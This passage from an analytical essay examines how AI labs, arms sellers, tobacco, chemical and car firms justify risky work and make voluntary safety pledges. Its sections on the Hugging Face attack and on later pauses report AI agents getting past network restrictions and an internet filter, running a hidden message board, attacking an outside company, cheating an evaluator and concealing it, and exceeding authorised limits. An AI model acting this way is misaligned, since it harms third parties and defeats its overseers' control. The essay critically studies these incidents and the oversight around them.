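- condemnation: say publicly that the practice is bad and that it would be better if nobody did it;
- regulation: hold yourself to the highest standard, and work for rules that would keep worse actors out;
- compensation: pay a considerable share of what it takes to compensate the people you harm.

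George fails the first duty if he keeps accepting promotions and bonuses for his productivity. An oil company fails it by signing contracts with one abusive government after another, always saying that some unnamed competitor would be worse. On regulation, Wisor suggests that a group of countries could agree on rules for buying oil and penalise countries that ignored them. He thinks a firm that leaves may still owe something to the people it dealt with, though less than if it had stayed.

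Wisor doesn't say how much condemnation or compensation is enough. These duties are still a useful test of whether a firm is sincere, because they are burdensome and a firm that used the argument only as an excuse would try to avoid them.

### Arms for influence in Yemen

Christensen's *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines a government that made this argument. Britain sold weapons to Saudi Arabia while a Saudi-led coalition was bombing markets, schools and hospitals in Yemen. By September 2020 the war had directly killed at least 7,825 civilians, and the United Nations blamed the coalition for most of the civilian casualties. Jeremy Hunt, then foreign secretary, wrote in 2019 that halting exports would surrender Britain's influence, and that Yemenis would be the biggest losers. Officials said British personnel stationed with the Saudi military were helping it obey the laws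 of war.

Christensen accepts that such a trade could be right. He imagines a man about to shoot at a suicide bomber in a crowded market, which will do more harm than good. Anne throws him her gun so that he won't use Ben's, which is less accurate, and fewer bystanders are hurt. Britain's sales would resemble Anne's throw only if Britain restrained the Saudis more than the next supplier would. Britain would have to do only slightly better if that supplier would certainly be France and France would impose almost no limits, but it would have to do more if the supplier might be Australia, which might be stricter. Not knowing who would replace Britain therefore raises the standard, because Britain was doing something that looked wrong and had to show that it wasn't making matters worse.

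Britain also had to make up for the harm its sales did. The sales undermined the Arms Trade Treaty, which Britain had ratified, and encouraged Saudi rulers to think they could behave as they liked and keep their suppliers. The likeliest replacements were already selling to the Saudis, so Britain's sales added to the encouragement they were giving. By continuing to sell, Britain gave up the chance to obstruct other sellers. When Germany stopped its exports, British politicians complained that BAE Systems could not deliver Typhoon jets, which German companies help to build. And if Britain did gain influence, Christensen argues, it had to keep using that influence to protect civilians for as long as it reasonably could.

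He concludes that Britain failed, mainly because the Saudis went on fighting viciously. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, since they might have fought even more viciously without British advisers. Britain was in the best position to show that, and a government selling arms to prevent unlawful strikes would have wanted to know how many there had been. But in June 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled the sales unlawful because ministers had not tried to decide whether earlier coalition strikes broke the laws of war.

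### "Someone other than Google"

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then a leading AI laboratory, the year before. That December Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI, a non-profit that planned to publish most of its research. In his email, Altman made the worse-actor argument plainly, with *r* close to 1 and Google as the worse actor.

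To limit the harm from racing, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. A firm that wanted a responsible leader, even if that leader was a rival, would make this promise. But OpenAI was free to decide whether a rival qualified, and it has never said that one did.

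In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft became the largest investor. Futurism links Microsoft's billions, and OpenAI's decision to stop sharing its technology, to the departure of the staff who founded Anthropic. OpenAI argued in its defence that donations could not fund this kind of technology and that publishing powerful models might be dangerous. Both points are reasonable, but they applied equally to the companies OpenAI was supposed to improve on.

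The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed how large *a* could be. Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried out a chatbot, and Microsoft's chief executive said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. Altman argues that gradual releases give society time to adapt while the systems are still fairly weak. ChatGPT gives this argument some support, since it made many politicians take AI seriously for the first time. But OpenAI's founders started it because they didn't trust Google to build AI first, and one of its main effects was to make Google go faster.

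### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. In his November essay, Amodei says he came to see the risks of AI as something developers could change rather than a fixed chance of disaster, so it mattered who built it and how. Under the strategy he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic would publish safety methods that other companies could copy, and show that responsible companies attract good staff. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a recruit says a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

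Anthropic has not replaced its rivals, so its case depends mainly on influencing them. Britain's case for selling arms to the Saudis also depends on influence, and Anthropic's should face the same test. Anthropic's influence has to do good that would not have happened anyway, and enough of it to make up for the harm the company does.

Anthropic has better evidence of its influence than Hunt offered. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks soon after its own, and that some companies now use similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, agrees that such frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some of this would probably have happened without Anthropic, since the British government was also asking developers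 for safety policies in 2023.

The evidence on speed is less favourable. Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, by the middle of 2022, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. Anthropic showed restraint at some disadvantage to itself, but the episode also suggests that a rival would soon have released a chatbot anyway. Anthropic has since moved to the front of the field.

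In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that this leads its rivals to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Amodei accepts that a company can lead by example from second place, though less powerfully. The stewardship claim depends on how much less powerfully, because if Anthropic could do most of the good from just behind the leaders, it would have little reason to push the frontier forward itself.

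### The promise to pause

When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it promised stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. According to GovAI, it also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This promise was important to the company's claim to be the better actor, since it limited the harm Anthropic would do even if others did worse.

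Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this with a worse-actor argument. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

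In its announcement, Anthropic gave more specific reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results of a long laboratory trial were too ambiguous to show that it was high.
- Governments had been slow to act on safety and had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
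- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. The research institute RAND had said that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes another line from TIME's report, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

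Anthropic replaced the old promise with three that depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which in practice means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
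| Every competitor with such a model clearly has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with a competitor whose safeguards are weak. Competitive pressure to go ahead would be strongest in that situation, and the old promise would have mattered most there.

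The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the company concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but goes ahead partly because other companies' systems would be dangerous anyway, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. This is an improvement because the company has to put the worse-actor argument in writing if it relies on it.

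### Was Anthropic right to drop it?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though he conceded that people could easily have thought the promise was binding. Anthropic's own best defence is that it could have kept the promise on paper by defining the safeguards for later models so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but instead said openly that it could not promise to meet the stricter standard alone. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

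But every company is free to pause. The promise was valuable because it told outsiders what Anthropic would do when pausing became expensive. Anthropic dropped the promise before its competitors had done what it feared. The difficulty of the safeguards is also a poor reason for dropping it, because difficulty doesn't make a model any safer, and the promise was meant for models that need protection nobody can yet provide.

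An unlimited pause might still have been a mistake. If Anthropic had stopped for years while less careful companies continued, it could have lost most of its influence for little benefit. But it could have promised something smaller, such as a two-month pause whenever a required safeguard was missing.

By November Anthropic was voluntarily doing something similar. It postponed a training run, paused the general release of new advanced models, and moved technical staff to safety and security work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company announced this 11 days after its shares began trading, when a delay might have hurt its share price. In February Kaplan had been talking about stopping altogether, so the delay does not necessarily prove him wrong. But it does show that Anthropic thought slowing down on its own was worthwhile,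 at least for a few weeks.

Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would find this out in time. A published list of the test results that would change Amodei's mind would partly answer this objection.

### How the firms measure up

OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied on the worse-actor argument, so both have Wisor's four duties.

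| Duty | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Mixed: publishes evidence against its own models, but gave up much of what was meant to set it apart from Google | Mixed: has accepted costly delays, but dropped its promise to pause |
| Condemnation | Fair: Altman agrees that the industry needs to slow down | Good: Amodei says so in detail and admits that Anthropic adds to the speed |
| Regulation | Mixed: asked for a licensing agency, then for protection from state laws | Fairly good: backed California's SB 53 and proposes speed limits, but helped to weaken SB 1047 |
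| Compensation | Weak: supported a bill to limit its liability for disasters | Weak, but opposes limits on its liability |

Musk used the argument again when he started xAI in 2023 as a safer alternative to OpenAI and Google. He set up the company the same month he signed the call for a moratorium, which casts doubt on how reluctant he was to build AI. Google and Meta were doing AI research before OpenAI existed and seldom present themselves as the lesser evil, so they have to justify their work on other grounds.

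Both OpenAI and Anthropic do worst on compensation. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed AI regulations. This is much better than the Illinois bill OpenAI supported, but other businesses already have to pay for their carelessness. Wisor expects more from someone who does objectionable work for a good reason. An officer who leads a raid to keep a more reckless officer from leading it must make sure the victims get compensation, however careful he was.

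Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and OpenAI's foundation has promised $25 billion for medical research and protection against the dangers of AI. These gifts are generous, but the donors choose who receives them, and a company has no claim on the money if a model breaks into its servers. Developers could accept liability for such break-ins without proof of fault. Anthropic, which the stock market valued at around $1.3 trillion at the end of November, could afford to do so.

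## Research pledges and voluntary rules in place of stopping

A firm that wants neither to stop nor to deny the danger can promise to investigate it, then fund research or adopt voluntary rules while it keeps selling the product. This is sometimes sensible, as in the food additive example, where a one-year study could change the decision. But the public is then relying on the firm's promise instead of a precaution, so it matters whether the firm would keep its word if the research went against it. If the firm chooses the research, judges the results and sets no deadline, it can keep selling indefinitely without breaking its promise.

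### The Frank Statement

In 1953 researchers reported that cigarette tar painted on the skin of mice caused cancer. Fourteen American tobacco companies and trade groups replied on 4 January 1954 with a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. The advertisement, *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* by the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC, 1954), denied that anyone had proved a link with lung cancer, but called the mere suspicion "a matter of deep concern". The companies promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through the new committee. They said a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would run the research, with advice from scientists who had no interest in the cigarette business.

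The sponsors did not say in the advertisement what they would do if the research showed that cigarettes caused cancer. But that year George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, said that if his company had any knowledge that it was harming customers, "we would stop business tomorrow". Another Philip Morris executive made much the same promise in 1972.

The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, avoided the most obvious ways of finding out whether smoking caused disease. Clarence Cook Little, the first chairman of its scientific board, testified in 1960 that it had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. He had also turned down animal experiments, saying they were relevant only to animals, and the committee had sponsored no studies of disease among smokers. The tobacco companies had picked the board, and none of its original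 members was known to think that cigarettes caused disease.

In a 1989 survey of scientists who received the council's money, only one in six said their research had anything to do with smoking and health, though most believed that smoking caused serious illness. The historian Allan Brandt argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) that the companies used such grants to create conflicts of interest among academics and the appearance of a scientific controversy. Some of the research was probably good science, but it could not have helped the companies decide whether to stop selling cigarettes.

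The promise may have been partly sincere in 1954, when many tobacco executives apparently expected science to clear their product. But by 1961 Philip Morris's own laboratory had found carcinogens in smoke, and the company neither stopped selling cigarettes nor asked the committee to investigate. The committee's successor lasted until a 1998 legal settlement required the companies to dissolve it. In 2006 a judge barred American tobacco companies from re-creating it, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*

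### Did Responsible Care reduce pollution?

The chemical industry made a more detailed promise. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade group adopted Responsible Care, a compulsory programme for its members. The same group, under an older name, had predicted ruin over vinyl chloride in 1974.

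The programme's six codes included more than 100 management practices but didn't say how much pollution a member had to cut. A company could in principle have met the waste reduction requirement by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress, and the association had not expelled any of them for falling short.

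King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme in 2000. They used the toxic emissions reports that plants must send to the EPA, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and the rest served as the comparison group. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

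Members polluted more than comparable non-members at the start, and they did not improve faster afterwards. In one statistical model they improved more slowly, but in another, which tracked changes within each firm, the difference was not statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during the study, so the second model was unlikely to detect a modest effect.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully say they belonged to an industry that was cleaning up. But after 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members kept to about their old pace. King and Lenox warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, and that the programme may have helped with things the study did not measure, such as accidents.

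A later study supports their main finding. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Because a firm's reasons for joining the programme might also affect its pollution, the study relied partly on conditions at the firm's other plants. If local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join, but that pressure does not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana.

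Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership did not reduce pollution. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7–9% compared with similar non-members. The average plant was cutting that figure by about 6% a year, so the difference was equal to roughly a year's progress. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not spread to the firm's other plants. That assumption is questionable, though they tested it.

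### Why poor performers join

A firm with a bad record has the most to gain from joining a voluntary program that nobody checks. After an accident, it can say that it was following accepted practice, and membership makes it harder for outsiders to tell it apart from cleaner firms. Economists call the result adverse selection, meaning that an offer attracts those one would least like to accept it.

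Suppose membership in a voluntary program costs $500,000 a year in dues and paperwork. It saves a dirty firm $5 million in lawsuits and bad publicity, but saves a clean firm only $1 million because the clean firm had less of both to avoid. Both gain by joining, but the dirty firm gains nine times as much. If customers notice that members are no cleaner than other firms, the clean firm may find that membership is no longer worth $500,000 and leave.

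Now suppose inspectors expel any member that does not clean up, and cleaning up would cost the dirty firm $6 million a year. Joining would then cost the firm $6.5 million in total and save it only $5 million, so it stays out, and customers can use the badge to help tell clean firms from dirty ones.

Responsible Care fits this account only partly. Firms that already belonged to the trade association had to adopt the programme, so many of the dirty members of 1990 had presumably joined the association for other reasons, such as lobbying. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left. The evidence that the programme failed to improve its members is stronger than the evidence that it attracted dirty ones.

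Antitrust rules limit how far competitors can punish one another, so effective penalties may have to come from outside. Nuclear power companies have an institute that inspects their plants. Twice it gave its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox think the threat of being reported to the regulator helps explain why self-regulation worked better in the nuclear industry, though that industry also had fewer firms and less competition.

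The chemical industry eventually accepted some of this criticism. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman replied that the industry had replaced its old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Like Weissman, DuPont promised to stop making a product if it proved harmful, and it eventually kept its promise. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, said in a newspaper advertisement in June 1975 that if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". *Du Pont*, a critical case study, reports that two weeks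 later a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish".

According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont then joined other chemical companies in spending $3–5 million on academic research into the theory itself, which was more than the tobacco committee had done. But it also asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years, and warned that industries tied to CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. The government restricted aerosols anyway. When the EPA proposed further limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise a lobbying group to oppose them.

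In the early 1980s scientists lowered their estimates of future ozone loss to 2–4%, so DuPont could reasonably say that the evidence did not yet require it to stop making CFCs. But it also stopped funding research on substitutes, which is hard to excuse in a company that might soon need them. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that the substitutes cost more than CFCs and could never compete with them. Regulation could have made them competitive, but DuPont was lobbying against it.

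In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried, and the company endorsed international limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve CFC production by 2000.

In early March 1988, Heckert still said that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Three senators had recently written to remind DuPont of its promise. Then an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by as much as 3% over some densely populated parts of the United States and Europe. Within days, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely, but it did not say when, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

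DuPont executives said that science alone had made the company decide to stop making CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt this, because DuPont was earning little from its main CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, roughly 2% of DuPont's sales. A cigarette company that kept the same promise would have lost most of its business.

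DuPont also couldn't control the evidence on ozone, because government and university scientists collected it and published the results. Anyone could therefore see when the company's condition had been met. DuPont held most of the evidence on PFOA itself, and kept quiet about it for years.

### Four marks of a serious pledge

The public has more reason to rely on a pledge if:

1. the firm says what would make it stop;
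2. outsiders can verify whether that has happened and whether the firm has kept its word;
3. keeping the pledge costs the firm something;
4. the firm does not use the pledge to block a law.

| Mark | Frank Statement | Responsible Care before 2002 | DuPont's 1975 promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping condition | None in the advertisement | None | Yes, but "reputable evidence" was vague |
| Outside verification | No, the companies picked the board | No, members graded themselves | Partly, since others measured the ozone |
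| Cost | Research grants | Dues, staff time and some equipment | Some research, then a product with low profits |
| Not used to block law | Failed | Disputed | Failed until 1986 |

Responsible Care is rated "disputed" because one critic, using the association's confidential papers, called it a publicity effort to avoid regulation, while its defenders said it went beyond the law. DuPont did badly on most of the marks but kept its promise after 13 years, so the marks are not a sure guide to what a firm will do. They do help outsiders decide how much to rely on its promise in the meantime.

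### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* that it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to learn how to control AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would lead the four-year effort. Computing power is the main thing AI researchers compete for, so keeping the promise would have been a substantial sacrifice. The promise was also more precise than anything in the Frank Statement.

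But OpenAI had not said what findings would lead it to stop building more capable models, and outsiders could not see how much computing power the team received. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI said it was moving the work into its other research groups.

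Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of its computing capacity would soon have shrunk. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would be about 2% of the 2025 capacity. If OpenAI had instead promised 20% of its current capacity, the team's allocation would have grown with the total.

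### Promises to stop at a threshold

Safety frameworks come closer to a stopping condition. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks within those thresholds. The companies' own documents are less firm. In 2025 Google DeepMind said only that it might put development on hold, and both Google and OpenAI said they might relax their safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

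OpenAI's 2025 framework was stricter on one point. The company would halt development of any model that reached the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at that level in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September the company confirmed that the model had reached the level. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

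The framework slowed OpenAI down and led to safeguards. But the company itself decided that the condition applied and that it had done enough to satisfy it, much as chemical companies graded themselves under Responsible Care. California's SB 53 at least requires a developer to follow its own framework, though the developer can rewrite it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they got past the network restrictions and set up a shared message board. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn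 how the test's scorer worked, rather than steal the answers.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). No human had directed the individual steps, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of a brief by a scientific panel set up by the United Nations. The agents had also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI rebuilt the service they had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents made a new board within days of the tests restarting.

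Safety frameworks mostly cover what a company should do after a test shows that a model is dangerous. In this case the test itself caused the damage, so a promise not to release dangerous models publicly would not have prevented it.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three break-ins by its models, and later a fourth. Anthropic looked for this evidence and published it, whereas the tobacco committee had avoided studies that might embarrass the companies funding it.

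### Evaluators with employee access

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators in, as Amodei proposed in September. Evaluators inside a company could see test results, staff complaints and plans for the next model, none of which an outsider can get from a published report. This is the companies' strongest promise on outside verification, and it requires them to give up some secrecy.

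But the evaluators can only look and warn. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a company to name the person who can stop a project, say when that arrangement began, publish figures that others can check, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop. They also want it to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long outsiders need to check one. If a company builds a new model every eight weeks and evaluators need twelve weeks to check each one, then after 48 weeks the company will have built six models and the evaluators will have checked four.

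Rosenbacke and colleagues defend starting with small voluntary steps. They looked at 50 older ways of controlling powerful people and institutions and found that nearly all began with one party adopting one rule. Banks, for example, agreed to supervision before the law required it. That is a fair reason to welcome the evaluators, but a list of well-known controls probably leaves out promises that led nowhere, so we can't tell from it how often a voluntary rule becomes binding.

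Microsoft's AI division took another kind of voluntary step on 14 September, when it published a draft code of conduct for its models. The draft requires that a model never resist correction or shutdown, which is a good rule, but it does not commit Microsoft to shutting any model down.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and create a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

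The auditor could become a real check if companies give it enough access and let it publish bad news. But an auditor hired by the company has a reason to please it, and the main published terms contain no stopping condition. The accord is also weak on the fourth mark, because Trump signed it while promising never to "stifle" AI. If Congress or the companies later cite the accord as a reason not to legislate, then whatever the signatories intended, it will have served the same purpose as the Frank Statement.

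Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Clayton might press the companies to keep their word, but he would need legal powers to force them to.

### When the companies did stop

OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped some work this year without waiting for their rivals. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding it for success.

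| Announced or reported in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident of more safeguards |
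| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported |
| November | Anthropic | A training run | At least six weeks |

Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity tests in August and the general release of new advanced models in November. OpenAI's September pause followed another escape. According to the Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's report, an agent in training got past a filter on internet access on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

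Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI made a costly decision based on its own evidence, which tobacco companies never did with cigarettes.

These decisions weaken the claim that competition prevents a single company from stopping. Most of the pauses lasted only weeks, though, and many followed incidents that could have exposed the company to lawsuits. A year-long pause would be a much harder test. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $1 billion a week. Anthropic could use some of the computing power to serve customers during a pause, but it would still have a strong financial reason to resume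 training.

The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to restart. OpenAI resumed its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. By late September, OpenAI had to pause again. An outside body with the power to approve the restart might have made the same decision, but the public would not have had to take OpenAI's word that the safeguards were ready.

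## How people inside firms come to believe the argument

Investigators can catch a firm in a lie by comparing its private papers with its public statements. But people often make the same arguments in private, to colleagues and to themselves. If they believe a bad argument, they may be less to blame for acting on it. They are also harder to stop, because a law against lying doesn't cover a mistake that a whole company shares.

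### Twelve interviews at British American Tobacco

In December 1996 the market research firm Research International held confidential interviews with 12 senior people at the head office of British American Tobacco (BAT), which wanted ideas for coping with lawsuits and regulation. In *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2012), Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues compared Research International's report on those interviews with BAT's internal papers. They searched an archive for 143 terms, retrieved 7,987 documents, many of them duplicates, and studied more than 1,784 in detail.

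The interviewees accepted that smoking raised some "delicate" issues. But they mentioned "again and again" that BAT sold a legal product and therefore had a right to operate. One pointed out that smoking, like dressmaking, was not outlawed in any country. They resented critics whose opinions, they thought, were now accepted as facts, and they complained that governments treated makers of drinks and cars more gently. They believed BAT was already a good corporate citizen and had only failed to show it.

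Fooks and colleagues trace three stages between these beliefs and BAT's public programme of social responsibility:

1. Managers dismissed the case against tobacco, so they put the company's loss of political influence down to poor public relations.
2. They blamed health campaigners, whom company papers described as extreme and emotional, and planned ways to weaken their influence. Staff scored outsiders on their attitude to BAT and on how easily they might change their minds.
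3. BAT put its managers' reasons into a published framework of nearly 5,000 words. The company wrote that governments should uphold its right to "conduct a legal and competitive business", and called second-hand smoke "a source of annoyance".

The programme was also of personal use to BAT's staff, who wanted something to say when friends and relatives of dead smokers criticised them outside work.

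The interviews are good evidence that senior managers did not think of themselves as wrongdoers, although the managers knew their employer had commissioned the report. The evidence that their beliefs produced the programme is weaker, because a company with no illusions about cigarettes would also have wanted fewer restrictions on selling them. Fooks and colleagues also treat appeals for "balanced" regulation as a neutralization technique, though a firm with a good case would make the same appeal. The managers' favourite argument started from a true premise, that cigarettes were legal, so they could defend that premise honestly without asking whether it was enough to support their conclusion.

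### The recall coordinator who owned a Pinto

Dennis Gioia had demonstrated against the Vietnam War and thought that most businesses behaved badly. He joined Ford in 1972 anyway, telling surprised friends that he could do more to change companies from the inside. According to Texas Public Radio (2020), he was 26 when Ford made him its recall coordinator. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (2013, first published in 1992), Gioia explains how he came to vote twice against recalling the Pinto.

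He inherited about 100 active recalls, more than half of them for safety. He looked for new problems that had a large number of cases or an obvious cause. Reports of Pintos "lighting up" after slow rear-end collisions had neither. One came with photographs of a burned car in which several people had died, and he filed it without flagging it.

Denny Gioia saw a burned-out Pinto at a Ford depot. Revolted, he put the car up for discussion. As he recalls in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Penn State’s Denny Gioia and The Homicide Prosecution Of Ford Motor Company*, his colleagues asked how many cases he had, and he had to admit that he had nothing to support a recall. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against one. They later learned that Ford had crash-tested 11 cars and that the fuel tanks of eight had ruptured. The other three had been modified to protect the tank. They compared the Pinto with other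 small cars, found it "merely the worst of a bad lot", and again decided against a recall, with Gioia's support.

Gioia explains this by what psychologists call a script, a mental routine for recognising a kind of situation and responding to it. He could not have handled the volume of reports without one. But his script for a safety problem required many cases or a known cause, so the Pinto looked like an ordinary run of accidents. The script also involved little emotion. Early in the job he woke at night worrying that he had missed something, but the worry soon faded. The legal office also discouraged alarm by banning the word "problem" in favour of "condition".

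He owned a Pinto himself at the time and sold it to his sister, so he can hardly have thought it was a death trap. But in this memoir an expert on scripts uses them to explain his own conduct, and he concedes that it may seem self-serving. He also repeats the mistaken story that Ford used its rollover calculation to decide about the Pinto's tank. His theory explains the first vote better than the second, when the office had crash data and discussed it deliberately. The office asked only whether the Pinto was much worse than its rivals, when it should also have asked whether a cheap part would save lives.

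### Judging one's own case

Gioia had a career at Ford to think of, but even a trivial stake can bias judgement. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes experiments in which pairs of students read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before bargaining over a settlement, each guessed what a real judge had awarded. Those playing the motorcyclist guessed almost twice as much, on average, as those playing the driver. An accurate guess earned a reward, so the students had no reason to bluff.

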